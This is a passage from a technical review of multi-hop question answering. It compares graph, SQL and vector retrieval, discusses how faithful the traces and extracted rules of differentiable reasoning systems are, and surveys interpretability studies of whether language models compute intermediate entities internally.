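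Amin (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, tested three designs on 20 questions about US company filings, with the same language model (DeepSeek V4 Flash) and three attempts at each question. One design searched passages by vector similarity. Another had the model write SQL, the standard query language for tables. The third, which Amin calls GraphRAG, had the model write a graph query to identify the relevant companies, after which fixed code collected their subsidiaries and the relevant passages. These are the numbers of successful attempts out of 15:

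| Question type | Vector retrieval | Generated SQL | Graph retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One document | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Counts and totals | 0 | 15 | 6 |
| Multi-hop | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Matching companies across documents | 6 | 14 | 15 |

A typical multi-hop question gave a person's name and required the subsidiaries and cybersecurity risks of every company where that person was an officer or director. Vector retrieval scored zero and could not have scored higher, because its index contained only the companies' descriptions of their risks, and Amin had chosen people whose surnames never appeared in those descriptions.

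The SQL and graph systems had the same facts, so the difference in their results comes from the method. The SQL system's six confident false answers all came from treating people with the same surname as one person. The graph system identified each person by the ID that the US financial regulator gives them. It also had fixed code for the later hops, while the SQL system had to write the whole chain itself. A SQL system with the same IDs and fixed code might do just as well, so the result isn't strong evidence for storing facts as a graph.

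The graph system was weak at counting. For a question about where most subsidiaries were incorporated, it correctly named Delaware but gave a count of 2,415, the figure for a single company, instead of 62,504.

On single-document questions, the vector system often failed to retrieve the right text even though it was in the index. A search for Moderna's supply-chain risks returned passages about the same risks at Entegris, NVIDIA and other companies. DrKIT's filter prevents this kind of error when it removes Mark Lindsay's birth year, and Amin acknowledges that filtering by company would probably fix it here. The vector system also used a small encoder and passages longer than the encoder could read, so a better one could score higher. With only five questions of each type, the scores are rough.

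*UnWeaving the knots of GraphRAG* (2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion. It compared vector retrieval with several graph-based systems on MuSiQue and three single-hop datasets, and Microsoft's GraphRAG came last on all four. The two studies use the same name for very different graphs. Microsoft's system extracts entities and relations from text and groups them into communities, so its graph can lose or distort facts. Amin built the graph from structured filings that already had reliable identifiers. Graph quality may therefore explain much of the disagreement.

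A model can get part of the benefit of a structured query by writing it, without running it on a database. In *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026), language models broke each question into SPARQL-style patterns in their written reasoning over retrieved text. This improved their answers on three multi-hop benchmarks, especially for the smaller model. The improvement came from splitting the question into hops, since the retrieved text was the same either way.

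### Updating and cost

To correct Garcia's birth year in a database, an engineer edits one fact, and the next query uses the new value. In DrKIT, the engineer must change the passage and recompute the vectors for its mentions, and other passages may still give the old year. Adding text is easier. DrKIT's Wikidata test used new articles and entities, so DrKIT doesn't need retraining for each addition. Query embeddings are usually harder to update because each entity needs a trained vector. UltraQuery, one of the systems that Gregucci and colleagues tested, doesn't need one, so it can work with new entities and relations.

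The two approaches also use computing resources at different stages. DrKIT does most of its computation in advance, when it builds the index, which took up 34 gigabytes for 5.23 million Wikipedia abstracts. With an added model to read the passages, DrKIT then took 1.3 seconds per HotpotQA question and scored 51.7 F1 for its answers, while the most accurate system that Dhingra and colleagues list took 133 seconds and scored 73.0.

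Language models have made structured queries easier to write, but these queries can be slow to run. In Amin's test, generated SQL took 10 seconds on average and 274 seconds in the worst case, while graph retrieval averaged 4.6 seconds and vector retrieval 1.3. Graph retrieval used the most tokens (words or word fragments), about 521,000 across all 60 attempts, compared with 144,000 for SQL and 118,000 for vector retrieval.

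The table compares structured queries with systems such as DrKIT and OPQL, and gives the main reason for each difference.

| | Structured query | Differentiable retrieval | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on WebQuestionsSP | 69.0 F1 | 51.9 Hits@1 | Mostly data: OPQL's memory had no entry for 45% of the questions |
| Coverage | Facts and relations in the database | Facts in the indexed text | Data |
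| Exactness | Exact for the query as written, which may be the wrong query | Ranked and approximate | Method |
| Large answer sets, counting and negation | Reliable if no relevant facts are missing | Limited by cut-offs and by weights that don't mark where the answers end | Method |
| Long chains | Every fact must be present, and longer queries contain more errors | Errors build up from hop to hop | Both |
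| Updating | Edit one fact | Recompute vectors for the changed passage and find any other copies | Both |
| Cost | Writing correct queries and running slow ones | Building and storing the index | Method |
| What a reviewer can check | The query's meaning and every matching fact | The retrieved passages and their weights, but not the meaning of a relation vector | Method |

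## Do the intermediate entities of differentiable retrieval explain its answers?

Systems such as DrKIT can list the entities that had weight after each hop, but this list may not show the reasoning behind the answer. Dhingra and colleagues checked this on 100 two-hop questions from the film benchmark MetaQA that DrKIT had answered correctly. The intermediate entities were also correct for 83 of the questions.

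The other 17 questions asked for genres, such as "What are the genres of the films directed by Justin Simien?" DrKIT should have gone from Simien to his films and then to their genres. Instead, it found the genre in one hop and copied it through the next. This is possible because a film's article usually names both its director and its genre, so the genre passes DrKIT's co-occurrence filter on the first hop. That may not be the whole explanation, since such an article usually gives the release year too, and none of the 17 questions asked for a year.

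These 17 traces wrongly list a genre where there should be films, but the error is useful because it shows a reviewer the shortcut, which they couldn't see from the correct answer alone.

Dhingra and colleagues also checked questions that DrKIT got wrong and found correct intermediate entities for 47% of them, so in roughly half of the failures the error came after the intermediate step. DrKIT answered 86% of MetaQA's two-hop questions correctly. If the checked questions are typical, it was right about 92% of the time when the intermediate entities were correct and about 66% of the time when they were wrong. A wrong intermediate entity is therefore a fairly weak sign of a wrong answer here, entirely because of the copied genres.

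The sample is small, so with 83 out of 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%. It also covers only two-hop questions about films, which MetaQA builds from eight relations and their inverses.

More importantly, the check compares the intermediate entities with the correct ones but doesn't change them to see whether the answer changes. DrKIT's co-occurrence filter provides some of the missing evidence, because it makes each hop's results depend on the previous list of entities. The answer therefore depends on the list as a whole, but may not depend on the top-ranked entity.

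### When the top entity leads to a different answer

Suppose a system is asked when the Grateful Dead's lead singer was born, and it spreads its weight over three people who sang with the band:

| Intermediate entity | Weight | Birth year |
|---|---|---|
| Jerry Garcia | 0.4 | 1942 |
| Bob Weir | 0.3 | 1947 |
| Donna Jean Godchaux | 0.3 | 1947 |

If the system adds up the weights that reach each year, as Cohen and colleagues' soft hops do, 1942 gets 0.4 and 1947 gets 0.6, so the system answers 1947. A trace that lists only the top entity after each hop would read "Grateful Dead, Jerry Garcia, 1947".

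The system has all three birth years right, and its answer of 1947 depends on two people who aren't in the trace. Garcia contributed nothing to it. Deleting his birth year would leave the answer unchanged, while deleting Weir's would drop 1947 to 0.3 and change the answer to 1942. A reviewer reading the trace would instead conclude that the system has Garcia's birth year wrong.

A better trace would show how much each intermediate entity contributed to the answer. Write z for an intermediate entity, q for the question and a for the answer. Then

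share of z = Pr(z | q) · Pr(a | q, z) / Pr(a | q)

For 1947, Weir's share is 0.3 × 1 / 0.6 = 0.5, Godchaux's is also 0.5, and Garcia's is 0. These shares give the same information as a provenance polynomial for a database query, with weights attached. The system can produce them without retraining, as long as it keeps the weights it has already computed.

The calculation is less exact for DrKIT, which scores each year by its highest-scoring mention instead of adding up the scores of all its mentions. If the relevance scores were equal and each singer had a separate article, DrKIT would answer 1942. But if one passage named both Weir and Godchaux next to 1947, their weights would add up to 0.6 and DrKIT would answer 1947. Garcia can also affect which mentions DrKIT finds through the averaged search query, even if his share of the answer is zero.

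### Rules that add up paths

A rule can explain many answers, while a list of entities can explain only one. *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and Cohen, 2017) introduced Neural LP, a system that learns rules for predicting missing facts in a knowledge graph. For example, a rule can chain two relations to infer that a company with an office in New York has an office in the USA, because New York is in the USA. The same rule applies to any company, city and country.

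Neural LP scores a candidate answer y for a starting entity x by adding up paths:

score(y | x) = Σ αₗ · nₗ(x, y)

Here αₗ is the confidence of rule l, and nₗ(x, y) is the number of paths from x to y that follow the rule. A company with offices in two American cities has two paths to the USA, so the rule counts twice.

A graph with 237 relations has 56,169 possible two-step rules, too many to learn a separate confidence for each. Neural LP instead learns a weight for each relation at each step. To recover the rules after training, it starts with an empty rule of confidence 1. At each step, it extends every rule it has so far with each possible relation and multiplies the rule's confidence by that relation's weight.

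This saves a lot of parameters, but the rules can no longer have independent confidences. Suppose the system has to learn who somebody's uncle is. Two rules are correct: a parent's brother and an aunt's husband. To include both, the system needs weight on "parent" and "aunt" in one step and on "brother" and "husband" in the next. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, then 0.7 and 0.3, it gets four rules:

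| Rule | Confidence | Is this person an uncle? |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's brother | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | Yes |
| Aunt's brother | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | Sometimes, but may be the father |
| Parent's husband | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | No, father or stepfather |
| Aunt's husband | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | Yes |

The top rule always uses the relation with the most weight at each step. Changing one relation lowers the confidence, and changing both lowers it further. "Aunt's husband" differs from the top rule in both relations, so it can't rank above the rules that differ in only one. The second-ranked rule must therefore share a relation with the top rule, whether or not that second rule makes sense.

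Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019) prove a general version of this in *DRUM*. If a system of this kind learns two three-step rules with no relation in common, it must also learn at least two other rules, each with at least as much confidence as the less confident of the original two. For Neural LP, this limit applies to rules of the maximum length, because the system has a separate mechanism for shorter ones.

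Sadeghian and colleagues also looked at the rules that Neural LP learned from data on family relationships. Two of its top three rules for "wife" were wrong, and so were two of its top three for "son". One of the wrong rules for "son" concludes that anybody's brother is also their son. The top rule for "wife" requires a chain of two "husband" facts, which probably never occurs in this dataset, so the rule probably never produces a prediction, however high its confidence.

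DRUM, the system Sadeghian and colleagues built, learns several sets of step weights and adds the results. One set can represent "parent's brother" and another "aunt's husband", without also producing "parent's husband" and "aunt's brother". They prove that with enough sets, DRUM can represent any collection of rules and confidences exactly, though training isn't guaranteed to find them.

Two computer science students, who didn't know which system had produced which rules, read down each ranked list until they found an error. For "sister", they accepted 3 of Neural LP's rules before the first error and 10 of DRUM's. For "father" the counts were 2 and 5, and for "uncle" they were 6 and 6. These ratings measure whether the rules are plausible, not whether they account for DRUM's predictions.

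### When do extracted rules match the model?

Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, answer that question with proofs. They call a set of rules sound if the model predicts every fact the rules derive, complete if the rules derive every fact the model predicts, and faithful if it is both. Soundness and completeness must hold on any dataset, not just the training data.

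DRUM predicts a fact when the fact's score exceeds a threshold. The usual way to extract rules is to keep those with confidence above a cut-off. Wang and colleagues prove that these rules are sound if the cut-off is at least as high as the threshold, because a single match is then enough for a prediction.

Completeness is harder because many weak matches can together produce a prediction that none would produce alone. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model diagnoses Alice with flu based on her contacts who have flu. Each such contact adds 1 to the score and the threshold is 1.5, so the model needs at least two. An ordinary rule can require a contact with flu, but it can't require at least two. The rule would therefore also diagnose people with only one such contact, but without it Alice's diagnosis is unexplained. Wang and colleagues prove that for some DRUM models, no set of ordinary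 rules is faithful.

The problem is severe in practice. On 12 benchmark datasets, rules extracted in the usual way, with the cut-off equal to the threshold, accounted for less than 7% of the models' predictions, and in several cases for none.

To fix this, Wang and colleagues add counting to the rules. The flu rule now requires that Alice was in contact with z₁ and z₂, that both have flu, and that z₁ and z₂ are different people. They prove that these extended rules can always match a DRUM model exactly, and give an algorithm that finds them.

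The algorithm is far too slow for most uses because it tries every combination of counts for every possible chain of relations. The family data have 12 relations, which DRUM can follow in either direction. That gives 24 one-step chains and 576 two-step chains, or 600 in total. Even if each chain could only be present or absent, there would be 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations.

Wang and colleagues propose two options that need less computation. One is to extract rules for a particular dataset. For each fact the model predicts, the algorithm collects every path between the two entities and writes a rule with the right counts. Together, the rules reproduce all of the model's predictions on that dataset, and they remain sound on others. Extraction took less than three minutes on every benchmark. This may be enough to audit answers already given. But if the data change, the rules may miss new predictions, and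 Wang and colleagues admit that rules with so many conditions can be hard to read.

The other option is to simplify the model. In a version called MMDRUM, only the strongest path counts, so a second flu contact makes no difference. Ordinary rules can then describe the model faithfully, and extracting them is fast. But MMDRUM can't combine evidence. For example, it can't learn that somebody born in a country and living there is probably a citizen, because that takes two separate connections between the person and the country.

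The effect on accuracy varied a lot. These are F1 scores for some of the 13 datasets they tested:

| Dataset | DRUM | MMDRUM |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 89.4 | 93.1 |
| FB15k-237, version 4 | 58.7 | 57.1 |
| WN18RR, version 1 | 74.8 | 68.4 |
| WN18RR, version 3 | 43.4 | 33.1 |
| NELL-995, version 1 | 85.4 | 31.9 |

On most datasets, the simpler model matched or nearly matched DRUM, but on one it found only 19% of the correct facts, compared with DRUM's 76%. An engineer would have to test the simpler model on the particular application before choosing it.

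*GLIDR* (Johnson, Kerce and Fekri, 2025) runs into the same difficulty. Its rules can branch and loop instead of following a single chain. During training, the system blends many possible relations at each place in a rule, and Johnson and colleagues say that the result generally isn't guaranteed to match any particular rule. Extracting a definite rule usually loses some accuracy, depending on how close the weights are to selecting a single relation at each place. An engineer can accept that loss and run the extracted rules in place of the network. The rules are then faithful by construction, because nothing else produces the answers.

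*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) studies a more basic test. It calls a set of rules consistent if at least one network could obey all of them. An inconsistent set proves that the extraction went wrong, but passing the test doesn't show that the rules describe the network under audit, since they may be obeyed only by some other network.

### Training on the right intermediate entities

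If a system learns only from final answers, one obvious remedy is to train it on the intermediate entities as well. Dhingra and colleagues tried this with DrKIT, using paths from the film database as labels:

| Training | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 84.4 | 86.0 | 87.6 |
| Intermediate entities too | 84.5 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

The labels raised scores slightly on two-hop questions but lowered them slightly on three-hop questions. They may still have been useful for audits. DrKIT's copied genres were already correct answers, so a version that went through the films instead would score no higher on those questions. Someone would have to recheck the intermediate entities to see whether the labels improved the traces.

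Labels made a bigger difference in *An Interpretable Reasoning Network for Multi-Relation Question Answering* (Zhou, Huang and Zhu, 2018), whose system answers questions from a knowledge graph. Training on the relations and entities along each path, as well as the answers, raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points on the paper's four sets of path questions. Each set has about 1,000 to 5,200 questions, far fewer than MetaQA, so the system may have had too few answers to learn the hops from them alone.

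Labels can also be too narrow. In two-hop questions about the 2014 World Cup, several players can fit the same description, but the label lists only one. The system almost always chose the right relations, but its intermediate entity matched the label only 53.1% of the time. Its final answer matched the label 52.8% of the time, although 98.1% of its answers were correct when any valid answer counted. Similarly, if a label listed only Garcia as the band's vocalist, training would penalise a system for finding Weir.

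Most datasets don't label the intermediate entities. *Improving Multi-hop Knowledge Base Question Answering by Learning Intermediate Supervision Signals* (He, Lan and colleagues, 2021) generates these labels with a teacher network. The teacher works forwards from the entity in the question and backwards from the known answer, and learns to make the two directions agree on the entities in between. A student network then trains on both these entities and the answers.

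Agreement between the two directions rules out many wrong entities, but not all. Suppose the question is when the Grateful Dead's rhythm guitarist was born, and the answer is 1947. Weir is the right intermediate entity, but Godchaux is also connected to both the band and 1947. The teacher must still use the question's wording to select Weir, and if it selects Godchaux, the student learns the mistake.

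Even perfect labels only make the listed entities correct, but don't ensure that the system uses those entities to reach its answer. If the system can also get the answer another way, such as from a score based on answer type or a language model's own prediction, it can learn to list Garcia and still get 1942 that way.

### Replacing a step with the correct one

Zhou and colleagues also tested their system by intervening in it. The system has a state, which starts as the vector for the entity in the question. At each hop, it predicts which relation comes next and adds that relation's vector to the state. It also subtracts a version of the relation from its representation of the question, so that it doesn't use the same words twice. For the question about the Grateful Dead's lead singer, the state would be roughly

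Grateful Dead + lead singer + birth year

When Zhou and colleagues replaced the predicted relation vectors with the correct ones, accuracy rose by 2.0 to 3.4 points across their four sets of path questions, reaching 98.0% on the easier two-hop set and 74.4% on the harder three-hop set. The answers therefore depend on the relation vectors.

On the easier two-hop set, the system's top relation was already correct almost every time, yet replacing it with the correct relation still raised accuracy from 96.0% to 98.0%. This is probably because the system uses a weighted average of all the relation vectors, not just the top one, and the small weights on wrong relations were enough to make some answers wrong. In those cases, a trace showing only the top relation would have looked correct even though the answer was wrong.

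The system displays intermediate entities that were correct 95.7% of the time on the easier two-hop set, but it doesn't use them to compute the answer. To display one, it finds the entity whose vector best fits the current state. The next hop then continues from the state itself. An engineer could delete "Jerry Garcia" from the display, or replace it with "Mark Lindsay", and the answer would be the same.

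This casts doubt on one of Zhou and colleagues' examples. They asked where the child of Joseph P. Kennedy Sr. died, and the system answered incorrectly. It displayed Rosemary Kennedy as the intermediate entity, and the knowledge graph has no record of her death. Zhou and colleagues present this as a diagnosis of the failure. But the system's state was still roughly "Joseph P. Kennedy Sr. + children", which would have been the same whichever child it displayed, so it hadn't selected Rosemary.

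A system that answers well can also display intermediate entities that are almost always wrong. Zhou and colleagues read an entity from each hop of Miller and colleagues' key-value memory network by the same method as its answer. On the easier two-hop set, the final answer was correct 91.6% of the time and the intermediate entity 1.6% of the time. They explain that the network searches for the final answer at every hop. Each hop's vector may also contain information about the intermediate entity in a form that the answer-reading step can't use.

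Replacing a step with the correct one can only show an effect on questions where the system was wrong or nearly wrong. Replacing a step with a wrong one would be a sharper test. If an engineer replaced "birth year" with "death year", the answer about Garcia should change from 1942 to 1995.

### Forcing one choice at each hop

The mismatch between the top entity and the answer arises because the system keeps several candidate entities or relations at each hop. An engineer could remove it by making the system keep only one per hop.

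With a hard choice, the system in the example with three singers would choose Garcia and answer 1942 instead of 1947. The trace would now be accurate, but it would describe a different system that is easier to explain, and wouldn't reveal how the soft system reached 1947. The new answer happens to be better here, but a system that picks the wrong singer can no longer recover at the next hop.

Hard choices also block the gradients needed to train these systems. An engineer could train with soft weights and switch to hard choices afterwards, but Yang and colleagues decided against this for Neural LP. They regard its weights as confidences in many rules that may all be valid, not as an approximation to one correct rule. This is right for uncles, since a system that had to choose between "parent's brother" and "aunt's husband" would miss some of them.

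Dhingra and colleagues' Wikidata test gives a rough idea of how much DrKIT's score drops when it passes only a short list of entities from each hop to the next. A version that did this, trained only on single-hop questions, scored 6.5 points lower on two-hop questions and 4.6 points lower on three-hop questions than the version trained on whole chains. The short list may account for only part of the gap, because the two versions were also trained differently.

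Some systems make hard choices from the start by training an agent with reinforcement learning to walk through a knowledge graph one fact at a time, with a reward for reaching the right answer. The agent leaves a single path that shows exactly which facts it passed through. But *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?* (2021) found that unreasonable paths were very common in multi-hop models, including these agents. The paper scored how well the paths made sense as explanations, and even the best multi-hop model scored 51.7% below the highest score its benchmark allowed. AnyBURL, a system that learns explicit rules, did better on both interpretability and accuracy.

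Much of this comes from the reward, which gives full credit to a wrong path that happens to reach the right answer. Training a query writer on answers alone has the same weakness. The path also doesn't show why the agent chose it. An agent's network may have learned during training that 1942 is a likely answer for the Grateful Dead, and then picked whichever path ended there.

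## Do models that store facts in their weights pass through the intermediate entity?

A language model that answers from its weights doesn't list the intermediate entities it used. Given the prompt "The birth year of the lead singer of the Grateful Dead is", it may continue with "1942". If it identified Jerry Garcia along the way, the only evidence of that step is in its hidden states.

Researchers have often found intermediate entities inside models that store facts in their weights, and in some cases have shown that the answer depends on them. They have also found many correct answers for which they couldn't detect any intermediate entity with their tools.

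### Reading a hidden state and changing it

A transformer processes a prompt in layers, and at each layer it has one hidden state for every token. The two tokens that matter most in the example are "Dead", where the model has read enough to identify the singer, and "is", where it has to produce the year.

One way to look for Garcia at "Dead" is to train a probe, a small classifier like those Elazar and colleagues used to read parts of speech. Training a probe requires many examples labelled with the correct entity.

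The logit lens needs no training. A language model turns its last hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. The logit lens applies the same calculation to a hidden state h from an earlier layer:

p = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here norm rescales the state and W is the model's output matrix. A high probability for "Jerry" at "Dead" is evidence that the state encodes Garcia. But the lens shows only single tokens and can miss information that the model stores in a different format from the one its last layer uses.

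Patchscopes gets the model to describe the state in words. Researchers write a second prompt with a few descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and end it with the placeholder "x". They then copy the state from "Dead" over the state at "x" and let the model continue. If the model writes that Jerry Garcia was an American musician, they count Garcia as readable.

Copying a state into a second prompt can make the model seem to have identified an entity earlier than it did. For example, the copied state might encode only "lead singer of the Grateful Dead", and the model might then identify Garcia while processing the second prompt.

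All three tools show only that information is present. To find out whether the answer depends on it, researchers use activation patching, which replaces a state in one run with a state from another. If the replacement comes from a prompt about a singer born in 1947, and the answer changes from 1942 to 1947, the answer depends on that state.

### The first hop is easier to find than the second

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this question. The researchers tested three sizes of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, on 45,595 two-hop prompts. In the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", for example, the intermediate entity is Stevie Wonder.

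The first-hop test used the logit lens to measure the probability of the first token of Stevie Wonder's name at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'", and compared it with the probability after a prompt about "Thriller", which Wonder didn't sing. The prompt with the right song gave the higher probability in about 70% of such comparisons, against 50% by chance. This is a lenient test, because a rise from one tiny probability to another counts as a success.

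For the second hop, they adjusted the hidden state to make Wonder's name more probable. They then checked whether the model's output moved closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in about 60% of cases, again compared with 50% expected by chance.

Both tests succeeded in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. But two unrelated tests with success rates of 70% and 60% would both succeed 42% of the time, so the averages are no evidence that a successful first hop made the second more likely. Results varied a lot by question type, and for up to 23% of types, both tests succeeded more than 80% of the time. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

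In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used Patchscopes to find where in the model each hop happens. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata and tested six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. To limit shortcuts, they dropped any question that a model could still answer with the starting entity or the first relation removed. They then compared questions that the model answered correctly with those it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

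The table shows how often Patchscopes could read the intermediate entity at the end of the first hop ("Dead" in the running example) and how often it could read the answer at the last token ("is"). The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Intermediate entity, correct answers | Intermediate entity, wrong answers | Answer, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
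| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 73% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 71% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 74% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 86% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 80% |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 77% |

In three of the six models, the intermediate entity was about as readable when the answer was wrong as when it was right. Finding Garcia in the hidden state would therefore not help much in predicting whether the model will get his birth year right.

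The last column gives an idea of how much Patchscopes misses. The model was about to give the correct answer in all these cases, but Patchscopes failed to read that answer at the last token in 14% to 29% of them.

On average, the intermediate entity became readable before the answer did. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, Patchscopes first read the entity at layer 7.7 and the answer at layer 16.9. Biran and colleagues suggest that this order can cause failures. If the model doesn't identify Garcia until a late layer, the remaining layers may not contain the fact that he was born in 1942.

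The timing only weakly supports this idea. The intermediate entity appeared later for wrong answers than for correct ones in four of the models but earlier in the other two, and the largest difference was three layers.

Their back-patching test is more direct. They copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token, then resumed the computation from there. The earlier layers could then process information the model had already computed. For up to 66% of the wrong answers, at least one choice of layers produced the correct answer.

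That figure is an upper limit, because nobody can pick the best layers without knowing the answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 ways to pair a later layer with an earlier one, so some successes may be luck. Still, the test shows that many failures don't come from a missing fact.

Pan and colleagues describe a study that found a failure other than hopping too late, in which the intermediate entity was too strong in the upper layers and outweighed the correct answer. In the running example, such a model would tend towards "Jerry Garcia" when the correct answer is "1942".

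### Replacing Texas with California

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic asked its model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and replaced the model's internal representation of the intermediate entity, Texas.

The researchers first break the model's internal activity into features, patterns they can label with a concept such as "Texas". They then build an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each feature contributed to other features and to the output. For this question, the graph led from "Dallas" to "Texas", and then from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin".

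When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce that answer.

But this evidence comes from one short chain of well-known places. The result may not hold for harder chains, such as those whose intermediate entity is a year, which models mostly failed in Yang, Kassner and colleagues' tests. Attribution graphs also treat attention as fixed, so they can't show why the model moved information from one token to another.

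### Longer chains don't always appear in order

Most of this evidence is from two-hop questions, which have only one intermediate entity. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran Patchscopes on questions with two to four hops from MQuAKE, a benchmark with labelled intermediate facts. They tested two fairly small and old models, GPT-J-6B and Llama3-8B.

The main analysis covers questions where the model answered both the full question and each hop on its own correctly. If the model takes the hops in order, the first intermediate entity should become readable at an earlier layer than the answer. The table shows the average layer at which each first became readable. The intermediate entity was read at the name of the starting entity, and the answer at the last token of the question.

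| Model | Hops | First intermediate entity | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J-6B | 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J-6B | 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On four-hop questions, Llama3-8B's answer was readable at an earlier layer than the first intermediate entity, a pattern Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. At the last token, the whole chain appeared in reverse, with the answer at layer 4.2 and the third, second and first intermediate entities at layers 6.1, 13.2 and 19.4.

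The averages for GPT-J-6B don't show the same inversion on four-hop questions, although only 42 questions qualified. Comparing averages can also be misleading, because each average includes only the questions where Patchscopes found the entity, and these may differ between columns. Liu and colleagues therefore also compared layers within individual questions, and found that inversion became more common as the number of hops increased.

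They explain this with a process they call recall-and-extract. In the lower layers, the model recalls many facts related to the question at once, at several tokens. These can include the final answer, even if the model hasn't yet identified the entities that lead to it. Attention in the upper layers then extracts the information needed to answer the question.

An answer readable at layer 4 may be little more than a guess from the wording, so Liu and colleagues also tested which states the answer depends on. They ran each question a second time with random noise added to the name of the starting entity. They copied one state at a time from the noisy run into the normal run and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell.

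In GPT-J-6B, early-layer states at the last few tokens mattered more than those at the starting entity, and their effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama3-8B, the last few tokens mattered much less than the starting entity.

The averages show the clearest inversion in Llama3-8B, but the early states at the end of the question had little effect in that model, which weakens the case that early answers drive the output. Llama3-8B may compute a preliminary answer there and then rely mostly on what it computes from the starting entity.

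Liu and colleagues call the early guess an "intuition-like signal" and acknowledge that this interpretation remains a hypothesis.

### Why knowing both facts isn't enough

Llama3-8B often failed multi-hop questions even when it could answer each hop separately. On such questions in MQuAKE, it got 59% right when there were two hops and 41% when there were four. The cause is hard to find in a model like this because nobody knows exactly which facts it saw together in training.

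Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* by training a small model from scratch on invented facts. It had 8 layers and learned 40,000 facts about 2,000 entities. The training data also contained 273,600 two-hop questions built from 95% of the facts. The model saw the other 2,000 facts only on their own.

After long training, the model answered new two-hop questions perfectly if both facts had appeared in other chains. It also learned to handle a first hop that had never appeared in a chain. But if the second hop had never appeared in one, accuracy stayed close to chance.

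To see why, suppose the model has learned Garcia's birth year only as a separate fact. When a prompt names Garcia, the lower layers look up 1942 and the upper layers just turn it into output. When the prompt names the band instead, the lower layers find Garcia, so the upper layers have to look up his birth year. They fail because training never required them to do this lookup for Garcia.

Zhang and colleagues support this explanation with several experiments. The logit lens showed strong evidence of the intermediate entity by layer 5, and the answer became more probable in later layers. They also replaced the state for the intermediate entity at layer 5 with one for the same entity from a different fact. Early in training, this swap usually ruined the answer, but it mostly stopped doing so around the time the model learned to answer new chains. Random noise in the same place still harmed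 the answer, so the model was using that state.

They also found that a simple linear formula could predict the final state from the state at layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but much less accurately for two-hop questions. This fits the idea that the upper layers only convert the answer for single facts but have to look something up for two-hop questions.

As another check, they trained the upper layers further on the 2,000 separate facts, presented as hidden states instead of names. This greatly improved the model's answers to the questions it had been failing, even though the training included no two-hop questions.

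A simpler remedy is to use the same layers for both hops. Zhang and colleagues trained a looped version, in which the model runs a block of four layers and then runs the same block again on the result. Whatever the block has learned about Garcia in the first pass is then also available in the second. The table gives its accuracy on facts that had never been part of a chain in training:

| Architecture and data | Second hop never in a chain | Neither hop in a chain |
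|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, invented facts | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, invented facts | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, Wikidata facts | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, Wikidata facts | 74% | 62% |

Looping works much like back-patching, except that it's built into the model, so nobody has to choose the layers afterwards. The model also has to use similar representations for an entity it has worked out and one named in the prompt. The cosine similarity between the two kinds of state was about 0 in the ordinary model, meaning they were essentially unrelated, and 0.81 in the looped model, where 1 would mean they point in the same direction.

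### Following a looped model through ten hops

Looping also helps with long chains. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can take only a limited number of steps in one pass, and Pan and colleagues describe depth as the main limit on reasoning that a model doesn't write out. A looped model can take more steps by running its block more times.

Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, looked for the intermediate entities in two looped models released by another group. Both models repeat a block of four layers and have learned facts about 200 invented entities. Each question gives the starting entity and the list of relations, and the training data contain only its final answer.

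The entities became readable to trained probes in the order of the chain. On 20-hop chains, the probes could follow roughly the first ten hops over six loops. But the model had been trained on chains of up to 13 hops and couldn't reliably answer 20-hop questions, so the readable entities were evidence that it had progressed along the chain, not that its answer was correct.

A separate experiment tested whether one model's answers depended on the intermediate entities. It used ten-hop chains that the model hadn't seen in training.

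1. At the start of a loop, they found how far along the chain the probes could read every entity with high confidence.
2. They picked a second chain that had a different entity at that point but the same relations still to follow.
3. At one token, they replaced only the part of the state that the probe used to identify the entity.
4. They let the model finish, and checked whether it gave the answer to the second chain.

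As a control, they replaced a random part of the state, with the same number of dimensions and the same size of change.

| Loop | Last readable entity | Answer followed the replacement | Answer followed the random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1st | 97.2% | 15.7% |
| 3 | 3rd | 94.3% | 18.8% |
| 4 | 5th or 6th | 79.1% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 8th | 88.4% | 20.8% |

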